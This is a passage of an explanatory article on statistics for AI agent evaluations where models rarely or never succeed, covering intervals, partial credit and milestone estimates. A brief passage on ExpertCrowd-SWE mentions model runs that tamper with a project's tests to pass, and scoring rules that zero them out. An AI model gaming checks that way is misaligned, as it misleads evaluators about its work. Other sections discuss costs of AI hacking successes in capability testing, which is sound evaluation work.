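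All of these figures assume independent runs. If a computer has too little memory for a task, 100 runs will fail for the same reason and be no more informative than one. The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test, so a better prompt or harness could raise the success rate above it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops similar limits for agents on multi-step tasks and states that these limits depend on assumptions the audits do not test.

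### Why the usual error bar fails

Many evaluation reports use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, or bell curve. It takes the success rate r observed over n attempts and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). When r is zero, the amount added and subtracted is also zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% even after only three attempts, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed.

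The formula goes wrong because it estimates the variation between runs from the results, and a series of failures contains no variation. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, has the same problem, since every sample drawn from ten zeros contains only zeros. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested several methods on simulated evaluations. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

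They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an adjusted formula that behaves well with small samples. For ten failures, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%. The exact method gives an upper limit of 31% if the evaluator splits the 5% chance of error between the two ends of the interval, as much software does by default, instead of putting it all at the upper end. The differences between these methods are small compared with the error of reporting no uncertainty.

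A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which success rates seem plausible before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the average of the updated distribution is 1/(n + 2), which is also the probability that the next run will succeed. After ten failures, that probability is about 8%, and there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 24%.

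A uniform prior assumes an average success rate of 50%, which is high for a task that every earlier model has failed. An evaluator who expected a rate of around 10% could choose a prior equivalent to having already seen eight failures. Ten more failures would then lower the average to 5% and the 95% limit to 15%. The extra precision comes from the evaluator's earlier beliefs, so a report should state the prior.

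The Bayesian approach also helps explain Anthropic's rule of thumb about broken tasks. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a task is broken and, if it works, considers every success rate equally likely. A broken task always produces 100 failures in 100 runs, while a working one has a 1 in 101 chance of doing so. After 100 failures, the probability that the task is broken is 92%.

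But suppose the benchmark's makers chose the task for its difficulty, and the evaluator expects a success rate of about one in a thousand. A working task would then produce 100 failures in 100 attempts about 90% of the time, so that result raises the probability that the task is broken only from 10% to 11%. The rule of thumb is therefore sound for tasks that a good model should manage, but much weaker for tasks at the limit of what any model can do.

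### Ten runs on one task or one run on ten tasks

Ten failures give the same 26% limit whether they come from one task or ten. If they all come from one task, the limit applies only to the success rate on that task. If they come from one run on each of ten tasks, it applies to the average success rate across the ten, and each individual rate remains almost unknown. For example, if a model can do one of the ten tasks half the time and the others never, one run per task will produce only zeros half the time. Ten runs per task would almost certainly include at least one success.

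In an extreme case from *Agents' Last Exam*, eleven pairings of a model and a harness each failed all 38 of the hardest tasks, with one run per task. The upper limit on each pairing's average success rate across those tasks is 7.6%. But the upper limit on its success rate for any particular task is 95%, because a model that succeeds 95% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing a single run.

The invented evaluation, with ten runs on each of five networks, gives three different upper limits on the success rate. The average rate across these five networks is at most 5.8%, and the rate on any one of them is at most 26%. The limit for networks in general is higher. Suppose a model can always break into some networks and never into others. Repeated runs on the same network then add no information, so the evaluator has in effect five observations, and the model might still be able to break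 into up to 45% of similar networks.

More runs therefore reduce the uncertainty from a model's inconsistency, and more tasks reduce the uncertainty from differences between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the two with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the results that comes from differences between tasks. An evaluator could use this to decide whether to add runs or tasks, but not when every result is zero, because then there is no variation to divide.

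There is a theoretical reason why running the same tasks more times cannot replace testing more tasks. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that, unless an evaluator knows something about how the test environments are related, in some cases no method does much better than testing each environment separately. Failure on a hundred tasks limits how likely success is on another only if the evaluator has reason to think that task is similar.

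In Nguyen's experiments, an agent attempted each of 128 programming tasks eight times and never solved 83 of them. Two altered versions of the agent made another eight runs on each task between them. In 664 runs on the 83 unsolved tasks, they succeeded 10 times, solving seven of the tasks at least once.

Nguyen attributes the result to chance rather than to the alterations. A task that the agent solves in 10% of runs has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs, and after eight failures the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 31%. The experiment can't rule out a small effect of the alterations, because a fair comparison would require eight new runs of the original agent on the same 83 tasks.

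The result also shows how pooling zeros can mislead. The original agent failed all 664 of its runs on the 83 tasks, so the rule of three would put its average success rate below 0.45%. The altered versions succeeded in 1.5% of their runs on the same tasks, more than three times that limit. The rule fails here because Nguyen selected the 83 tasks for having no successes. Among the 128 tasks, some that the agent can occasionally solve will have failed all eight runs by chance, and the selection includes them. Anyone who picks out the unsolved tasks from a larger benchmark and then calculates a limit from the same runs makes this mistake.

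### Why very hard tasks carry so little information

An evaluator usually wants to know how capable a model is, and a success rate is only a means of estimating that. Item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university entrance tests, connects the two. It places the test taker's ability θ and the task's difficulty b on the same scale and gives the probability of success as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

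This is an S-shaped curve. P is 50% when ability equals difficulty, close to 0% when the task is far too hard, and close to 100% when it is far too easy. The number a sets how steep the curve is in the middle.

The information in one run measures how precisely its result lets us estimate ability. It equals the curve's squared slope divided by the variance of the result. The slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance of a pass-or-fail result is P(1 − P), so the information is a²P(1 − P). It is greatest when P is 50% and falls toward zero as P approaches zero.

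| Probability of success | P(1 − P) | Runs needed to match 100 runs at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | about 25,000 |

Results on a very hard task are consistent because nearly all of them are failures, but this consistency isn't informative if a much better model would fail nearly as often. A hundred straight failures put P below 3%, which means the model's ability is at least 3.5/a below the task's difficulty. They set no lower limit on ability, because a model that can barely form a sentence would produce the same results.

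*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of curve for whole benchmarks. It gives the example of GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models that would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so that easier benchmarks can separate models that the harder ones cannot.

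Ho and colleagues' difficulty estimates are weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Most scores on these lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where a benchmark that is slightly too hard produces much the same scores as one that is far too hard. They therefore think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of such benchmarks. If so, forecasts based on these estimates would predict that models will begin to succeed later than they actually will.

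More simply, a benchmark can be treated as a sensor that works only within a certain range. The error in a model's estimated ability is the noise in its score divided by the slope of the curve relating score to ability. If the noise is the same at every score, the error at 1% is 25 times as large as at 50%. Constant noise is an acknowledged simplification, because scores vary less near 0% and 100%. If the only noise is chance in pass-or-fail runs, the error at 1% is five times as large as at 50%. Assuming constant noise therefore exaggerates how quickly a benchmark loses its sensitivity, but on either assumption the error grows without limit as the success rate approaches zero. An evaluator can learn far more by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty than by repeating ones that are much too hard.

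### What would one success cost?

A low success rate can still matter in practice if attempts are cheap. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. At a success rate of 1% and a cost of $1 per run, a success costs $100 on average.

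Irregular gives two examples from its own tests. In one, a model had to exploit a mistake in how encryption was used. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. In the other, it had to exploit a known software flaw and move between machines on a network. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at about $40 per run, or $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either amount. Yet an evaluator who made 20 runs on the encryption task would have spent about $76 and had a 71% chance of recording a score of zero.

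The $100 cost of a success on the 1% task is an average. Someone who spends that much has a 63% chance of at least one success, and needs to spend about $300 for a 95% chance. The calculation also assumes that failed attempts do not harm the attacker. This is realistic for a criminal who can try many targets and needs only one, but much less so for a spy who wants to enter one well-defended system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and lead them to block the way in. For the spy, the chance of success in the first few attempts matters more than the cost.

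When a model has never succeeded, we can't estimate its expected cost per success, but we can use the rule of three to set a lower limit. If n runs at a cost of c each have all failed, the success rate is probably below 3/n, so the cost per success is probably above nc/3, a third of the money spent. Irregular argues that evaluators should report how much they spent before giving up, and contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one they abandon after $2. Provided each sum paid for at least a few dozen runs, a success would probably cost more than about $3,300 in the first case and about 67 cents in the second. If the model becomes ten times cheaper to run, both limits fall to a tenth, because the same money buys ten times as many attempts.

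## How does partial credit measure progress on unfinished tasks?

When a run fails, an evaluator can still give credit for the parts of the task the model got right. The simplest way is to count milestones, which are defined intermediate points that a grader can check separately. A grader can also add up points for weighted criteria, or measure how far a number such as a program's speed has moved toward the best possible value.

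### Counting milestones

To set milestones, an evaluator usually does the task herself, or hires an expert to do it, and lists what a finished result must contain. She turns each item into a yes-or-no check and groups related checks. After each run, a program or an AI judge applies the checks to whatever the model produced.

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 office tasks. An agent has to research a topic on the web and present the results in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The researchers call the milestones "checkpoints" and the individual checks "steps". A task has about 25 steps on average, such as checking whether a title is in the right colour or whether a cited website supports a claim.

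Suppose an agent has to build a spreadsheet comparing ten cities, and one (invented) run goes like this:

| Checkpoint | Steps passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
| Population figures for the ten cities | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Table laid out as requested | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Formulas for density and totals | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Chart of the results | 0 of 2 | 0% |

KNOWS has four ways of scoring it:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
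|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 if every step passes, otherwise 0 | 0% |
| Average successful checkpoints | 1 of 4 checkpoints has every step right | 25% |
| Average checkpoint fraction | (90% + 100% + 50% + 0%) / 4 | 60% |
| Step fraction | 15 of 20 steps | 75% |

The agent scores 25% on average successful checkpoints, 60% on average checkpoint fraction and 75% on step fraction. Finding the tenth population figure would have doubled the first score to 50% but raised the second only to 62.5%. The first measure is still all-or-nothing for each checkpoint, so it can stay flat and then jump, just as a success rate can. The step fraction moves smoothly but gives more weight to checkpoints with more steps, so half of the marks in this example are for looking up populations.

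Gill and colleagues tested seven combinations of a model and a harness, and six of them had a success rate of zero. A selection of the results, in per cent:

| Agent | Success rate | Average successful checkpoints | Average checkpoint fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in the Comet browser | 2.7 | 35.4 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.5 with screenshots | 0 | 21.8 | 49.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with screenshots | 0 | 16.7 | 42.5 |
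| Claude Opus 4.7, text only | 0 | 6.4 | 17.0 |

Letting Claude Opus 4.7 see the screen helped it a great deal, which showed up in its partial scores but not in its success rate.

### Weights, caps and gates

If every step counts equally, a correctly coloured title earns as much credit as a correct figure, so many graders assign a weight to each criterion. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, each a request by an experienced engineer to change existing software. The basic score is the sum of w_i × c_i, where w_i is the weight of criterion i, c_i is the share of that criterion the run earns, and the weights add up to 1.

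Two further rules prevent good work elsewhere from outweighing certain faults. The engineer can mark an essential criterion as a blocker, which caps the score of any run that fails it. A gate is a condition that carries no marks, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, but a run that breaks it scores zero. For example, a run that earns 0.85 in basic marks scores 0.85 if it passes every blocker and gate, 0.60 if it fails a blocker with a cap of 0.60, and zero if it tampers with the tests.

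Seven current models attempted each task five times. One model had no valid run on one task, which leaves 699 model-task pairs. In 564 of those pairs (81%), no run earned full marks, so all-or-nothing scoring would have given every run a zero. With partial credit, only 14 pairs (2%) scored zero on every run.

Partial credit let the evaluators distinguish one of the weaker models from the others. Gemini 3.8 Flash earned full marks in 3.8% of its runs, while Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max did so in 1.0% to 3.0% of theirs. The four models' partial scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, with Gemini clearly ahead and the other three still too close to separate.

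Not all of the 14 remaining zeros show a lack of progress. On a task about cancelling jobs in a queue, Claude Opus 5.5, the top model overall, scored zero five times because of a gate, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. A score above zero can be just as uninformative as a zero. On the hardest task, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%, probably because each met the same small criterion and little else.

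Longer tasks leave more runs with scores near zero. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks with a 90-minute limit. Ten models did not fully complete any task. Average partial scores still distinguished some of these models. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.25 and Grok 4.20 averaged 0.10, though neither reached 0.95 on any task. Kimi came close five times, with a best score of 0.94. But 31% of all runs scored below 0.05, and for those runs partial credit barely reduced the floor effect.

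### Placing a result between useless and perfect

Some tasks have no milestones to count because the result is a single number. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four hours to improve the training algorithms in ten machine learning projects, then ran the modified code from scratch and measured the model it produced. The raw results cannot be averaged because the projects use different measures, such as solve rate, ratings of how attractive the generated images are, and prediction error.

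The researchers first chose a progress coordinate for each project, a version of the result that always rises with quality and on which equal steps represent equal progress. They then fixed three reference points. An uninformative model, such as one that guesses, scores 0. The project's original code, run under the same conditions, scores 0.1. The best possible value scores 1. If φ is the progress coordinate, a result x that is no better than the original code scores

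0.1 × (φ(x) − φ(uninformative)) / (φ(original) − φ(uninformative)),

and a better one scores

0.1 + 0.9 × (φ(x) − φ(original)) / (φ(best) − φ(original)).

The scale used to measure progress can change the score. In one project, the agent has to remove many of a language model's parameters while harming its predictions as little as possible. The result is measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so 1 is perfect. The original code gives 53.4, and one agent reduced this to 16.2, which is 71% of the distance to 1. The score instead uses the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average prediction error. This fell from 3.98 to 2.79, or 30% of the distance to 0, so the agent's score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37.

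Across 290 attempts by 29 configurations of models and settings, the average score was 0.166. In 124 attempts the score was below 0.1, meaning that the agent made the project worse or produced no usable model. A pass/fail test of whether the agent improved the code would give all 124 a zero, but the finer scale separates them. For example, in a project that trains an agent to solve puzzles, the original code reached a solve rate of 17%, and two submissions that reached 8.6% and 15.4% scored 0.05 and 0.09.

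The scores still depend on the choice of reference points. A perplexity of 1 would require predicting every word with certainty, which no model can do with ordinary text, so 30% understates how much of the achievable improvement the agent made. The scale also squeezes everything worse than the original code into its lowest tenth. In a project where guessing gives 50 points and the original code gives 74.9, a one-point gain just above the original raises the score nine times as much as a one-point gain just below it. That suits a benchmark about improving on existing methods, but an evaluator tracking weak models would need to give the lower range a larger share of the scale.

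### Twelve models and one research task

A small experiment from August 2026 shows how partial credit could have revealed progress years before full success. A researcher gave 12 OpenAI models, released over about three years, three attempts each to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei.

In the original experiment, a small neural network, the judge, must identify a handwritten digit from only six of the image's pixels. Two players take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Each chooses its pixels with a search program that looks ahead through possible moves. A correct reproduction must train the judge on sparse pixels and implement the game. The researcher listed 14 requirements for this and counted how many each attempt met.

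GPT-3 went wrong soon after starting on the digit classifier. GPT-3.5 defined the classifier correctly, but then failed to train it on sparse pixels, had the players choose at random, or made other conceptual mistakes. GPT-4 still got neither the classifier nor the debate right. GPT-4 Turbo often left the hardest parts as empty placeholders, and GPT-4o either did the same or got the search wrong. o1 was the first to write a real search and debate, in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying player help the honest one.

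Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed by an all-or-nothing standard. Most attempts by GPT-5 and its successors substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6. Recording only successes would have shown almost nothing until GPT-5 and then a sudden new ability, even though the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5.

The p^L formula predicts this pattern, since a model has to meet each of the 14 requirements about 95% of the time to meet all of them in half of its attempts.

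The experiment is more an illustration than a test. It covers one task, which the researcher picked as a motivating example. Three attempts per model are too few to date the first success precisely, and the later models may have seen more discussion of the 2018 paper in their training data.

The biggest limitation is that the researcher wrote the list in 2026, when models could already do the task. The paper was already public in 2023, so an evaluator could have written the same list then, but she would not have known from a rising count whether success was two years away or ten. The list would have been of little use for the earliest models, whose attempts, the researcher notes, were so far from correct that a checker would have had almost nothing to grade.

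### Good marks for the wrong work

A model can meet many criteria and still produce something useless. One slide deck in KNOWS had an average checkpoint fraction of 54% and a step fraction of 59%, but Gill and colleagues judged it unusable because its layout was a mess. The stricter measure, average successful checkpoints, was 14%, which is closer to how a user would judge the deck.

Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, makes the strongest case against partial credit. The benchmark has 223 professional tasks in which the obvious approach is wrong and the instructions don't warn the model. In one, a manager wants a performance improvement plan, a formal list of goals for an employee whose job is at risk. The employee has sued a previous employer and is the only person who understands three critical systems. Every leading model wrote a conventional plan. Such a plan would include goals like taking part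 in code reviews, and the employee could later claim in court that colleagues had refused to cooperate.

Each task has five mandatory criteria, which test whether the response identifies the real problem, and two groups of lesser criteria, ten in all, for depth and quality. A response that misses any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise it scores 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i, where g and i are the shares of the first and second groups that it meets. Claude Opus 4.6 did best but scored zero on 158 tasks, on which it met about 60% of the first group of lesser criteria. GPT-5.4 met about 55% and mid-ranking models 40% to 50%. Without the mandatory criteria, thorough, well-presented answers to the wrong question would have earned these models respectable scores.

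Maloo also argues that the gate measures a real step in ability, because the eight best models all averaged between 77% and 84% on the tasks where they passed it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every passing response starts with 40%, which narrows the spread of scores. If each model met the same share of both groups of lesser criteria, those averages would mean that the models met between 61% and 74% of these criteria. A single AI model judged all the responses, and Maloo has no results from human experts to show how often a competent professional would pass.

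A strict gate also brings back the problem that partial credit is meant to solve. A response that meets four mandatory criteria gets the same zero as one that meets none, and none of the 16 models passed the gate on 107 of the 223 tasks. ExpertCrowd-SWE uses gates on only 14 of its 100 tasks. They reduced 2.3% of runs to zero, and blockers capped the scores of another 7.8%. Removing both rules would have raised the models' scores by 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points without changing their order.

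Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model's legal documents today needs the gated score, because a plan with one fatal flaw may be worse than no plan. To judge whether the next model might succeed, they should also count how many mandatory criteria the current one meets.

### When partial credit and full success disagree

Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ClawForge*, found that partial credit may rank models quite differently from the success rate. The two rankings would be roughly the same if partial credit were simply a more sensitive measure of the same ability. The study tested seven models on 362 office tasks in which some of the work already existed but was incomplete, outdated or wrong.

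| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial credit | Rank by full completion | Rank by partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 0.787 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.3% | 0.747 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.9% | 0.808 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 40.6% | 0.824 | 4 | 1 |
| o3 | 39.5% | 0.807 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 0.788 | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.9% | 0.740 | 7 | 7 |

The correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Lai and colleagues conclude that some models reliably get most of a task right, while others finish more tasks but do worse on the rest. Some of the disagreement is probably noise. With 362 tasks, chance moves each completion rate by about 2.6 percentage points, and the top four models are within five points of each other. Li and colleagues compared models that differed more in ability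 and found a correlation of 0.74.

Even so, there is good reason to expect partial credit and full completion to disagree. In one ClawForge task, a to-do item for a product release is out of date, and the agent has to remove it, add the correct one and schedule a matching meeting. An agent that adds the new item but leaves the old one has completed part of the task, but the list now contains two conflicting instructions. Finishing the task requires noticing and cleaning up such leftovers, and a model can be bad at this even if it is good at everything else.

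For this reason, Lai and colleagues report both numbers, as do most benchmarks with partial credit. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, reports that the best agent completed 20.6% of them and had an average partial score of 54.8%. On the longest tasks, completion fell toward zero while partial scores stayed high, a gap that shows the agents were making progress but failing to finish.

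A partial score of 55% doesn't mean that the model is 55% of the way to success or has a 55% chance of succeeding. The model may have lost marks through small slips or because it cannot do one step at all, and the average score alone doesn't show which. Evaluators can check which criteria the model misses, and some also multiply its milestone success rates to estimate its chance of completing the task.

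### Easy steps and unexpected routes

Most tasks begin with steps that nearly any model can do, such as opening the right file. If a quarter of the marks are for such steps, a model that can do nothing else scores 25%. These marks raise nearly every model's score without helping to tell the models apart.

*SUPER* (2024), an early benchmark about running other researchers' code, shows how partial credit can reward incorrect work. Its graders looked for landmarks, which are messages in the program's output that suggest a step has succeeded, such as a notice that training is complete. The best agent reached 74.9% of the landmarks on a set of 152 smaller problems but got only 46.1% of the answers right. Some of that gap is real progress, but a training program that runs with the wrong settings also prints that training is complete, so the agent can earn that landmark despite the error.

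Landmarks can also miss good work. SUPER takes its landmarks from one expert's solution to each task, so an agent that solves the problem another way may never produce the expected messages. On the full-length tasks, one agent based on the open model Mixtral got 1.1% of the answers right while reaching none of the landmarks. It may have found another route or guessed, but either way the landmark score, which was meant to detect faint signs of progress, was lower than the score for final answers.

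A common remedy is to check the end result instead of the steps taken. *OSWorld 2.0* compares the final state of the computer with about 27 checkpoints per task, which the agent can meet in any order. It also had two people complete each task independently and then ran several leading agents on it, to see whether the checkpoints missed valid solutions or rewarded invalid ones. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent could earn credit with a driving route.

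Weights can keep easy steps from dominating the score. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* gives little weight to checks of file formats and simple examples, and most of the marks are for harder cases that the agent cannot see. Vrdoljak and colleagues test their graders by rejecting a task unless the reference solution scores exactly 1 and both the untouched software and a change that only adds a comment score exactly 0. For 35 tasks they also wrote a different valid solution, which has to pass, and for 42 tasks they wrote a lazy solution, which has to score low. These checks fix the two ends of the scale, but they cannot show that a run scoring 0.6 is better than one scoring 0.4.

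### Can graders judge the parts reliably?

Partial credit requires many more judgments than a single pass or fail, and some of them are matters of opinion. Gill and colleagues asked an expert to repeat 100 of their graders' decisions on individual steps. The expert agreed with the graders on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64. That is decent, but it leaves many errors in a benchmark with 2,716 steps.

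Narrow questions seem to make grading more reliable. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) cites Odysseys, a web-task benchmark where marking separate checkpoints agreed with human judgments better than asking an AI judge to rate a whole run. The paper also warns that verdicts on an agent's individual actions can depend on how the labels are worded and on the judge's biases. The judge therefore uses a checklist to decide whether the run met each requirement of the task, and can abstain if the record lacks enough evidence.

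Random grading errors distort partial credit less than they distort an all-or-nothing score. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps, with each error independent of the others. A perfect 25-step result would receive partial credit of 97% on average, but it would pass every step only 47% of the time.

When models are weak, wrongly accepting missing steps matters more than wrongly rejecting completed ones. A grader that accepts 10% of missing steps gives an average score of 10% to a model that has done nothing, and on a very hard benchmark that could be most of the score. An evaluator can measure this error by grading an empty submission before treating a small score as progress.

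## Can the chance of full success be estimated from milestones and expert help?

Partial credit measures how much of a task a model gets done, but someone judging a risk usually wants to know how likely the model is to finish. If it has never finished, an evaluator can try to estimate this from its success at separate parts of the task. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024), which tested models for abilities such as hacking and deceiving people, proposed methods for doing this. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) then compared estimates from the two main methods with real success rates.

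### Four ways to estimate a success rate

Phuong and colleagues use their methods in a fixed order, moving to the next only when the one before gives no estimate:

| Method | When to use it | Estimated probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Full runs | First | Successes / runs |
| Milestones | No full run succeeds | P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁) |
| Expert best-of-N | The model never gets past some milestone | Product over all steps of 1/(i(i + 1)) |
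| Reference solution | Everything else fails | Product of the probabilities of all tokens in a human-written solution |

M₁ to Mₙ are the milestones, and i is the position of the expert's chosen action in the model's list of suggestions. The original milestone method also uses a Bayesian prior, which this simplified formula leaves out.

The reference-solution method is the weakest of the four. The evaluator takes a human-written solution and multiplies together the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of the solution's reasoning and actions, given everything before it. If the solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each of them 90%, the product is about 7 in ten billion. But the model might regularly solve the task in slightly different words, so the product is only a lower limit on the success rate and may be too low by many orders of magnitude.

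### What milestones gain

Suppose a task has two stages and a model completes each in one attempt out of 20. It finishes the whole task in 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400 of its runs, so 100 full runs have a 78% chance of containing no success. About 95 of those runs end in the first stage and provide no information about the second.

With the milestone method, the evaluator makes 100 attempts at the first stage and 100 at the second, starting each second-stage attempt with the first stage already complete. If the stages are equally long, this costs about as much as 100 full runs. She can expect about five successes at each stage, and multiplying the two success rates gives an estimate near 1/400. Compared with 100 full runs, the chance of estimating zero falls from 78% to about 1%, and the variance of the estimate is about 9.5 times lower. If she can stop full runs as soon as they fail the first stage,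 the same money buys about 190 of them, and the milestone method's variance is only about five times lower.

This is because small probabilities are disproportionately hard to measure. If the true success rate is p, the variance of the rate measured over N attempts, divided by p², is (1/p − 1)/N. For full runs in this example, that is 399/N. When independent estimates are multiplied, their relative variances roughly add, so the two stages, with N attempts each, give 19/N + 19/N = 38/N. Højmark and colleagues prove that milestones never increase the variance if every stage gets as many attempts as the full task would have.

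The table shows what happens if the evaluator divides the same task into more stages of equal length and difficulty, with 100 attempts at each:

| Stages | Success rate at each stage | Chance of estimating zero | Typical error relative to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full runs) | 0.25% | 78% | 200% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.2% | 64% |
| 4 | 22% | under 0.1% | 38% |
| 8 | 47% | under 0.1% | 30% |
| 16 | 69% | under 0.1% | 27% |

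The first division helps most, and going beyond eight stages gains little. Each extra milestone also adds an assumption about how the model must solve the task.

### The same idea in engineering

Engineers have a similar problem when they estimate how likely a tall building is to fail in an earthquake, because a well-designed building almost never fails in a simulation. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) explains a solution that Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed in 2001.

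An engineer simulates the building under, say, 1,000 random earthquakes and records how far the roof moves each time, but it never moves far enough to count as a failure. She keeps the 100 earthquakes that moved it furthest and sets a threshold just below them, which a random earthquake passes about 10% of the time. She then makes small random changes to those 100 to generate 900 more that also pass the threshold, going back to the previous version whenever a change falls below it. The worst tenth of the new set gives her a second, higher threshold. She repeats this until at least a tenth of a set counts as failures, then multiplies the shares together to estimate the chance of failure.

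Zuev applied this to an artificial problem with a true failure probability of one in 10 billion. Using nine thresholds and 9,100 simulations, he estimated the probability at 1.58 in 10 billion. Sampling directly the same number of times would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing even one failure.

*Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to an older technique, importance splitting. Researchers have begun to apply both to language models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often small models would choose a particular token when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Existing methods that searched for an input that made the model choose the token often found none and returned an estimate of zero. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026)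 applies subset simulation to increasingly severe responses from models whose inner workings the evaluator cannot see.

Subset simulation has an advantage over the milestone method because no failure can bypass a threshold. For example, a roof that has moved 50 centimetres must have passed 40. The milestones of an agent task are a person's guess about how the agent will do the task, and an agent may finish without passing them.

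### Where should the second stage start?

An agent can attempt the second stage only once the first is complete. Phuong and colleagues used a human-written solution for the first stage. Højmark and colleagues usually picked one of the model's own successful attempts at random, and used a human solution only when there were none. They also carried over the number of messages the agent had left, so an agent that used more messages in the first stage had fewer for the second.

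For agents that work on a computer, the evaluator has to restore the files as well as the conversation. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that saves the workspace and the agent's context whenever the agent passes a milestone, then starts later attempts from that saved state. The system is meant for collecting training data, but an evaluator could use the same method.

A human solution can bias the estimate in either direction. It is usually cleaner than the model's own work and may reveal how to approach the rest of the task, which makes the next stage easier. But the model may also struggle to continue work that is organised differently from its own.

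Starting a later stage from the model's own successes is more realistic, but there may be very few of them. In one task, an agent had to change a short program, run it and change it again based on the output. Only seven of its 100 attempts at the first stage succeeded, all with poor code. Starting the second stage from those seven gave an overall estimate of 0.1%, while starting from a human solution gave 4.3%. The researchers took the true rate to be 1% and concluded that the poor code had biased the 0.1% estimate downward.

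Poor code alone would not cause a bias, because full runs also reach the second stage with poor code. A more likely problem is that 100 attempts from seven starting points are much less informative than 100 independent ones. The 1% is also uncertain, because it comes from one success in 100 full runs, which is compatible with any true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. We therefore cannot tell from this case which starting point was better.

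Newer benchmarks have much more data. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 100 chains of related software bugs, nearly all with three bugs. The models fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from code in which the earlier bugs had been fixed correctly, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

The gap between these figures overstates how much correct starting points inflate milestone estimates. The second figure includes bugs that the model attempted after failing an earlier one, while the milestone method only counts attempts that follow a success. The share of chains in which a model fixed every bug is a fairer comparison. It was 20.0% from correct code and 17.0% from the model's own code, so the correct starting points raised the estimate by less than a fifth.

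The gap between isolated stages and continuous work can be much larger. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that agents score above 80% when they begin each stage of a software project from a clean copy, but at most 38% when they build on their own work. An evaluator could not multiply these scores as success rates, because they combine new features with damage to old ones and include work done after failures. They still point to a risk for the milestone method, since agents kept adding features but also broke existing ones, and those faults spread to later stages.

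Multiplying average stage rates can also mislead. GPT-5.5 fixed 61%, 70% and 76% of the first, second and third bugs in Jin and colleagues' chains when it started from correct code. Multiplying these averages gives 33%, but the model fixed every bug in only about 24% of chains. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers kept only chains in which another model had fixed more than half of the bugs, which favours chains with one hard bug and two easier ones. An evaluator should therefore multiply the stage rates within each task before averaging across tasks.

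### A test on ten tasks

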